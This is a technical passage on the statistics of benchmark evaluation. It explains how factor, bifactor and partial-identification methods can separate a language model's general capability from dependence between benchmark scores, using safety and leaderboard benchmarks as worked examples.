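OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, so a model that refuses too readily does badly on it. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench lie between −0.67 and −0.77. A negative correlation violates conditional association, so no single trait can raise all these scores. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes those two correlations positive, but AHB and TruthfulQA still have a correlation of −0.56. A simple average of the eight scores would partly cancel out what they measure.

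Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard the need for at least two factors as robust, but the exact number is less certain. The comparative fit index and one version of parallel analysis favoured three, while another version favoured two. When they fitted the individual items directly, a criterion that penalises extra unknowns also favoured two, although a third factor improved predictions for models left out of the fit.

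### Another capability, or a nuisance factor

A second factor could be a real ability or come from the way people test models. As with training on test tasks, we can't tell which from the loadings. Factor analysis also doesn't determine the axes uniquely. Suppose two uncorrelated factors A and B, each with variance 1, explain a set of scores. The factors (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and they explain the covariances equally well. If A were capability and B were familiarity with a test format, each new factor would mix the two. Analysts usually choose the axes that are easiest to interpret, which is reasonable but adds an assumption.

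The third safety factor is hard to interpret. AdvBench and Health-ORSC have a correlation of 0.58, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret what they share as the handling of harm in context. But they are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching, in which a program searches a model's answer for set phrases. If a model refuses in unusual words, the program could mark its refusals on both benchmarks as failures. The factor may therefore reflect how models phrase a refusal. Because it is based on only two benchmarks, it is also hard to distinguish from an error that the two share.

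Evaluators could test whether string matching causes the extra association between AdvBench and Health-ORSC by marking the same answers again with a different judge for each benchmark. If the association disappeared, string matching would be the likely cause. If it persisted, they could rule out string matching, though the benchmarks might still share something else, such as similar prompts.

The trait specific to IFEval raises the same problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its strong link with chat templates could mean that instruction training gives models a useful skill, but it may also partly reflect test conditions, because a chat template changes how the prompt is formatted. Running the same models with and without the template would separate these explanations.

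Whether Claudiness counts as capability depends on what the score is for, as it did for training on test tasks. For work on a large codebase, transferable skill at agentic tasks counts as capability. In an index of general capability, the same skill can act as a nuisance factor. If half of the index's benchmarks were agentic, a model could rise in the ranking through this skill alone, and replacing some of them with mathematics tests would lower its rank even though the model had not changed.

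## Ways to recover the trait when scores depend on each other

When scores may depend on each other for reasons other than capability, an analyst can group them, add nuisance factors to the statistical model, hold known causes of the dependence fixed, collect better scores, or report a range instead of a single value. Each remedy replaces the assumption that all the scores are independent given capability with a different assumption.

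### Blocks of dependent benchmarks

The theorems for three scores need three measures that are independent given the trait, but a measure can consist of several scores. We can therefore put all the benchmarks that may depend on each other into one block and treat their results as a single measure. The new assumption is that different blocks are independent given the trait. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the lists of scores in three blocks, then

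p(b₁, b₂, b₃) = ∫ p(b₁ | θ) p(b₂ | θ) p(b₃ | θ) p(θ) dθ

This is the equation we started with, except that p(b₁ | θ) now gives the probability of every combination of scores in the first block. The scores within a block can therefore depend on each other to any degree. The theorems only require each block as a whole to carry enough information about the trait. In their 2009 paper, Allman and colleagues call such a block a "clumped" variable and use it to apply Kruskal's theorem to many statistical models with more than three measures.

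Suppose six benchmarks form three overlapping pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6). As in earlier examples, the trait has variance 1, every loading is 1, every error variance is 0.5, and overlap adds 0.3 to the covariance within each pair. Covariances are then 1.3 within pairs and 1 between them. Applying the three-covariance formula to benchmarks 1, 2 and 3 would give benchmark 1 a trait variance of 1.3 instead of the correct 1. If we average each pair first, each average has a variance of 1.4 and any two averages have a covariance of 1. The formula then gives the correct trait variance, 1 × 1 / 1 = 1, and leaves an error variance of 0.4 for each average.

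We can also measure the overlap. One benchmark from each pair is enough to find the loadings, which imply a covariance of 1 between benchmarks 1 and 2. The observed covariance is 1.3, so the remaining 0.3 comes from overlap. The mean of all six scores has an error variance of 0.4 / 3 = 0.13, compared with the 0.08 we would calculate by treating the six errors as independent.

Now suppose one marking program scores benchmarks 3 to 6 and adds 0.1 to the error covariance between the second and third pairs, while each error variance stays at 0.5. Those four benchmarks must go into one block, which leaves only two blocks. We could multiply the loadings of benchmarks 1 and 2 by k and divide the other four loadings by k without changing any covariance between the blocks. The covariances inside a block don't help, because we have allowed any dependence there.

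The only limit on k is that error variances can't be negative. The average of benchmarks 1 and 2 has a variance of 1.4, so k² can't exceed 1.4. The average of the other four has a variance of 1.25, so 1/k² can't exceed 1.25. Capability could therefore account for anywhere from 53% to 93% of benchmark 1's variance; the true figure is 67%.

An analyst who ignored the marking program and kept three blocks would get 61% for benchmark 1 and 73% for benchmark 3. Both figures are slightly off, so a weak link between blocks may do less harm than merging the blocks. Re-marking benchmarks 5 and 6 with different software would be better still.

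Some structures with fewer than three blocks can be identified if we know exactly which benchmarks affect each other. Allman and colleagues (2014) analyse four pass/fail measures linked in a chain, where each measure depends directly only on its neighbours and on a hidden class with two possible values. All four measures belong to one block, but the pass rates can be identified for almost all parameter values, except for which class is which. The proof requires the dependence between the two middle measures to differ in strength between the classes. The model has 15 unknowns and the results provide only 15 independent probabilities, so we have little chance of noticing a missing link in the chain.

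Finding where a block ends mostly means tracing where the items and scores came from. The shared templates and topics that Li and colleagues suspected are visible in the items. Overlap can also link benchmarks indirectly. If a compilation takes items from three otherwise separate benchmarks, including it merges all four into one block, and leaving it out gives three separate blocks.

With more than the minimum number of measures, we can also allow some pairs to be dependent and assume the rest are independent. *Propensity score analysis with latent covariates* (2019) calls this sufficient conditional independence. It warns that a statistical model with many dependent pairs may be identified even though its measures carry more information about another latent variable than about the intended one.

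### Testlet and bifactor statistical models

Blocks allow any dependence among their members. We can learn more from the same scores if we are willing to say what form the dependence takes. In a bifactor statistical model, each score depends on the general trait and on one specific factor, which it shares with the other benchmarks in its group:

Xⱼ = λⱼθ + γⱼsₖ + eⱼ

Here sₖ is the specific factor of group k, such as familiarity with its question format, and γⱼ is the score's loading on it. All factors have variance 1. Analysts usually assume that the specific factors are uncorrelated with the general trait and with each other, and that the remaining errors eⱼ are independent. For single items marked right or wrong, they put the same sum inside a logistic function.

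A testlet is a group of items with something in common, such as a reading passage. The testlet statistical model adds the restriction that loadings on the specific factor are proportional to loadings on the trait:

Xⱼ = λⱼ(θ + τₖsₖ) + eⱼ

The number τₖ measures how strongly the group's common feature affects its scores. With three groups of two benchmarks, the covariances between groups give the λs, as they did for blocks. The one covariance left over within each group then gives τₖ. Without the proportionality, that covariance gives only the product of the two γs, so the group needs a third benchmark to find them separately.

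The bifactor form can also identify the trait from only two groups, where blocks fail. Suppose one group contains benchmarks a, b, c and d, and their covariances with the other group show that all four have the same loading on the trait. We don't know that loading, so we call its square q. If one specific factor explains the rest of the covariance within the group, the leftovers must satisfy a tetrad equation:

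(c_ab − q)(c_cd − q) = (c_ac − q)(c_bd − q)

Let the true loadings on the trait be 1 and those on the specific factor 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The four covariances are then 1.08, 1.48, 1.12 and 1.32. Multiplying out cancels the q² terms and leaves 0.12 = 0.12q, which gives the correct value, q = 1. If the four specific loadings were equal, as the testlet form would require here, the equation would become 0 = 0 and would not determine q. Even the uneven loadings are of little use in practice, because with error variances of 0.5 and 96 models, the coefficient of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.12.

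In the bifactor models that Fang, Xu and colleagues (2020) study in *Identifiability of Bifactor Models*, each item measures at most one specific dimension besides the general ones. The paper also cites a finding that bifactor models tend to fit better than competing models, whatever process produced the data. So although a bifactor model fits the Open LLM Leaderboard best, that doesn't show that the leaderboard has a bifactor structure.

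### When specific factors correlate with the trait

The assumption that specific factors are uncorrelated with capability may well be false. Developers of the most capable models may also give them the most practice with exam questions. Suppose a score is

X = θ + 0.5s + e

where s is exam practice and has a correlation of 0.6 with θ. We can split practice into a part that follows capability and a part r that is unrelated to it, so that s = 0.6θ + 0.8r. Substituting this gives

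X = 1.3θ + 0.4r + e

This has the form of an ordinary bifactor model with uncorrelated factors, so it fits the scores perfectly. But the loading on capability is now 1.3 instead of 1, so the variance attributed to capability is 1.69 instead of 1. If we let the correlation between factors vary, we could choose other values and adjust the loadings to match, and we couldn't tell from the scores which was right. Analysts fix the correlation at zero to get a single answer, which in effect attributes to capability everything that rises and falls with it.

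The mistake may be harmless for ranking models. If each group's r is independent of the others, the general factor is still θ, and practice makes the scores better indicators of it. But if every developer started giving its models the same amount of practice, a one-unit rise in capability would raise the score by only 1 point, and an estimate that still used the loading of 1.3 would understate the differences between models.

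A correlation between the specific factors of two groups adds to the covariance between those groups, which the ordinary bifactor model attributes to the general trait. Hardy and colleagues fitted a version that lets the benchmarks' specific factors correlate with each other but not with the general trait. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) lists at least two measures per group as a necessary condition for identifying this version.

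Two measures per group are not always enough to recover the trait. Grayson and Marsh showed in 1994 that some composed CFA models, the class covered in *A general theorem and proof for the identification of composed CFA models*, aren't identified if factors correlate freely and certain columns of loadings are weighted sums of others. The testlet form meets the condition on loadings because its general loadings are a weighted sum of its specific ones. An analyst who allows testlet effects to correlate therefore can't separate what those effects share from capability.

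Another approach is to replace the single trait with a separate trait for each group of benchmarks. Suppose benchmarks 1 and 2 measure reasoning, benchmarks 3 and 4 measure programming, and the two traits have a correlation of ρ. Then c₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, c₁₃ = λ₁λ₃ρ and c₂₃ = λ₂λ₃ρ, so c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ is still λ₁². The unknown ρ cancels unless it is zero, which would make the ratio zero divided by zero. Gu (2022), in *Blessing of dependence*, proves a similar result for traits that are either present or absent. With exactly two measures per trait, dependence between the traits makes identification possible, and analysts can test for that dependence in the observed results. The strong correlations between benchmark scores on leaderboards therefore help. However, if benchmarks 1 and 2 share items, the first recovered trait will be reasoning plus whatever those items have in common.

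### Holding known causes fixed

Some common causes are on record, such as a model's base model, its size, or the account that submitted it. If z is the recorded cause, we can replace the original assumption with independence given both θ and z:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃ | θ, z) = p(x₁ | θ, z) p(x₂ | θ, z) p(x₃ | θ, z)

We can then apply a recovery theorem separately to each group of models that share a value of z. We must also be able to match the classes across groups, which we couldn't do in the earlier example of models with and without tools. Allman and colleagues (2014) show that when there are two classes, one benchmark unaffected by z is enough to match them. If tools change pass rates on benchmarks 1 and 2 but not on benchmark 3, then the class with a 90% pass rate on benchmark 3 in one group must be the class with that pass rate in the other.

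Holding z fixed may remove part of the trait, because z may affect capability as well as errors. Jin and colleagues' comparisons within a base-model family carry the same risk. Size is the clearest example. Larger models score higher partly because they are more capable, so holding size fixed removes the variation in capability that is due to size. Suppose the trait has variance 1 and a shared nuisance factor adds 0.1 to every covariance. If size accounts for 60% of the trait's variance and is unrelated to the nuisance factor, the trait's variance among models of the same size is 0.4. The nuisance factor's contribution to each covariance then rises from 10% to 25% of the trait's contribution.

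Controlling for something the scores affect can create dependence between their errors. Hardy and colleagues' contributor categories also record whether a model is still available. If developers withdraw models with poor average scores, then among the remaining models of a given capability, those with bad luck on one benchmark will tend to have had good luck on another. Their errors would be negatively related even if the errors were independent before any models were withdrawn.

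### The structured capabilities model

Kearns proposes a statistical model, called the structured capabilities model, that includes an AI model's size without removing its effect on capability. Size influences several latent capabilities, which determine the scores, and each score has its own error. Kearns fitted it with five latent factors to the scores of 4,395 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, after applying a logit transformation that allowed for random guessing. Kearns also fitted versions without size and versions without the logit.

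In the table, a lower root mean square error of approximation means a better fit. The other columns describe the largest factors in each version.

| Version | Error of approximation | Share of common variance, largest factors | R² of those factors with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 0.088 | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
| Logit scores, without size | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
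| Logit scores, with size | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in the first row is a proxy for size, and that including size shows it to be illusory. The second row contradicts this explanation, because the logit transformation broke up the dominant factor before size was included. The new factors also correlate with size about as strongly as the old one did, so the structured version has not separated capability from size.

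Measures of fit conflict on whether size belongs in the statistical model. When Kearns added size to the logit version, the Akaike information criterion, which rewards likelihood and penalises extra unknowns, improved from 222,038 to 218,743, but the chi-squared measure of misfit rose from 1,547 to 2,127. Adding size creates 19 new covariances, one with each task, and the model has only five coefficients to fit them. That adds 14 constraints, and the rise of 580 in chi-squared is far more than chance would produce. Size evidently helps to predict the scores, but some of its relationship with them doesn't pass through the five factors.

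Kearns also hid each task in turn and predicted its highest scores from the other 18 tasks. The structured version had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. It beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one task, on the order of events, accounts for about 70% of that difference. The principal components came from raw scores and the latent factors from logits, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

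Before fitting any factors, Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This shows that size doesn't explain all of the correlation, but what remains isn't necessarily due to capability. All the scores came from multiple-choice questions and the same evaluation software, and adjusting for size removes neither of these common causes.

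### Designing benchmarks to fail separately

Besides making statistical adjustments, evaluators who can collect new scores can arrange the testing so that as few causes as possible affect more than one block.

| Design choice | Common causes it removes | Common causes that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written private items | Shared items; copies of test questions in training data | Training on similar tasks; later leaks |
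| Separate authors and sources | Near-copies, common passages, inherited wrong answers, one author's style | Topics and formats that all the authors chose |
| Different prompts for each benchmark | Effects of one template or set of instructions | Trouble with a whole format, such as multiple choice |
| Separate evaluation code and judges | One program's marking errors; one judge's favouritism | Mistakes that the programs or judges have in common |

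To work well, sets of private items need separate authors, because one person can easily give two sets the same style or misconception. Keeping the items private also requires the evaluator to control who sees them, which is difficult when the models run on their developers' servers.

Evaluators can also make scores less dependent on each other by using different prompt templates for each benchmark. Suppose a template's effect on a score varies among equally capable models with a variance of 16 squared points, and the effects of different templates are independent. If two benchmarks use the same template, their errors have a covariance of 16. Averaging both benchmarks over the same eight templates reduces this to 2. Using four of the templates for one benchmark and the other four for the second reduces it to zero. Each score then has a variance of 4 from wording instead of 2, but these errors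 are independent, so averaging over more benchmarks can reduce them.

An analyst can identify capability from benchmarks that also measure other skills. *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data* (2017) gives a design with three factors in which every item measures two, and all three are identified as the number of items grows. The combination of skills has to vary across benchmarks, though, because an analyst can't separate capability from a skill that every benchmark also requires.

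None of these choices removes the effect of training on exam problems. The best way to reduce this common cause is to make one block a different kind of measure, such as success in real work, which is less likely to depend on familiarity with exams. It could serve as a third measure in Deaner's approach.

### Limiting the dependence and reporting a range

When dependence remains, an analyst can assume a limit on its size instead of assuming independence. In the earlier example, where only benchmarks 1 and 2 overlap, their observed covariance was 1.3 and the other two covariances were 1. If the overlap contributes δ to the 1.3, the formula gives a trait variance of 1.3 − δ for benchmark 1 and 1 / (1.3 − δ) for benchmark 3. An analyst who believes that δ lies between 0 and 0.4 would report that capability accounts for 60% to 87% of the variance in benchmark 1 and 51% to 74% of the variance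 in benchmark 3. Both ranges include the true value of 67%.

Item lists can narrow these ranges. If two equally long benchmarks share 60% of their items and the same answers count for both, their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The error variance of benchmark 1 is 1.5 − (1.3 − δ) = 0.2 + δ, so δ = 0.6 × (0.2 + δ), which has the single solution δ = 0.3. If the tester ran each benchmark separately and the correlation could be as low as 0.38, δ could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.3, and capability would account for 67% to 78% of the variance of benchmark 1.

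We can also calculate how much dependence would overturn a conclusion. Suppose two models' mean scores over ten benchmarks differ by 0.8 units, and each benchmark score has a normal error with variance 0.5. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.32 and is statistically significant. If a component shared by all ten benchmarks accounts for w of the 0.5, the error variance of each mean rises to 0.05 + 0.9w. The difference stops being significant at the 5% level once w reaches 0.037, which is only 7% of each benchmark's error variance. Anyone reporting that one model is better should be able to argue that the shared component is smaller than this.

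Published ranges may address a problem other than dependence between scores. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, study how a hidden quantity affects an outcome when several measures of it follow different curves. They limit how much the curves can bend, and estimate that limit from the data if there are at least four measures. They don't set a limit on how dependent the errors can be, because they assume that each error averages zero whatever the values of the trait and the other errors. They also assume that each error's variance doesn't change with the trait, which is doubtful for scores near 0% or 100%, though they note that a longer proof could relax this assumption.

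Their estimator splits the measures into two halves and divides by the square root of the covariance between the halves. If capability contributes 1 to that covariance and shared errors add 0.3, the estimated effect is too small by a factor of √1.3, or about 12%. Ogut and Yin applied the method to five measures of how exposed occupations are to AI, and their range for the effect on employment extended only 1.2% either side of the estimate. Four of the five measures were ratings by language models that used the same scoring instructions, so shared errors are plausible. The range allows for differences in curvature between the measures, but not for shared errors. In simulations, the bias grew as the errors became more correlated.

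### Ranges that allow any dependence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, drop the independence assumption entirely. In their setting, language models label texts as toxic or not, and researchers want to know the true share of toxic texts. For benchmarks, the AI models correspond to the texts and pass/fail tests to the labelers. The unknown is π, the share of models that have some capability.

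If the tests may depend on each other in any way, any value of π from 0 to 1 fits the results, because capable and incapable models could have the same distribution of results. Assuming that capable models do at least as well as incapable ones doesn't help, since identical distributions satisfy that assumption too. Chen and colleagues prove that any procedure that always reports an interval, and whose interval contains the true π at least 95% of the time, must then report the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

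Outside evidence about a test's accuracy makes the range informative. Suppose validation studies show that at least a share a of capable models pass the test and at least a share b of incapable models fail it. If the overall pass rate is w, then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ π ≤ w / a

The upper limit holds because capable models alone contribute at least aπ to the pass rate. The lower limit holds because capable models contribute at most π and incapable ones at most (1 − b)(1 − π). If 30% of models pass, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, then between about 22% and 37.5% of models have the capability.

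A second test can narrow the range without assumptions about how the tests are related, because π must satisfy both sets of limits. If 28% of models pass a test with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, π can't exceed 31%, so the combined range is 22% to 31%. Narrowing the range this way requires separate results for each test. In Chen and colleagues' application to toxic texts with three language models, using each model's own accuracy made the range about half as wide as using only the number of positive votes.

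Without validation data, an analyst can still explore what different assumptions imply. Suppose models pass an average of 4 out of 10 tests, and we assume that capable models average at least 6 and incapable ones at most 2. Then π lies between 25% and 67%. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting such results separately as sensitivity analyses, because all the information about π comes from the assumed gap between the groups.

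Validation data would be more convincing, but someone has to establish which models have the capability, perhaps through long testing by experts. The accuracy figures must also hold for new models. If the test's questions leak into training data after the validation study, more incapable models will pass, and the study's value of b will make the lower limit too high.
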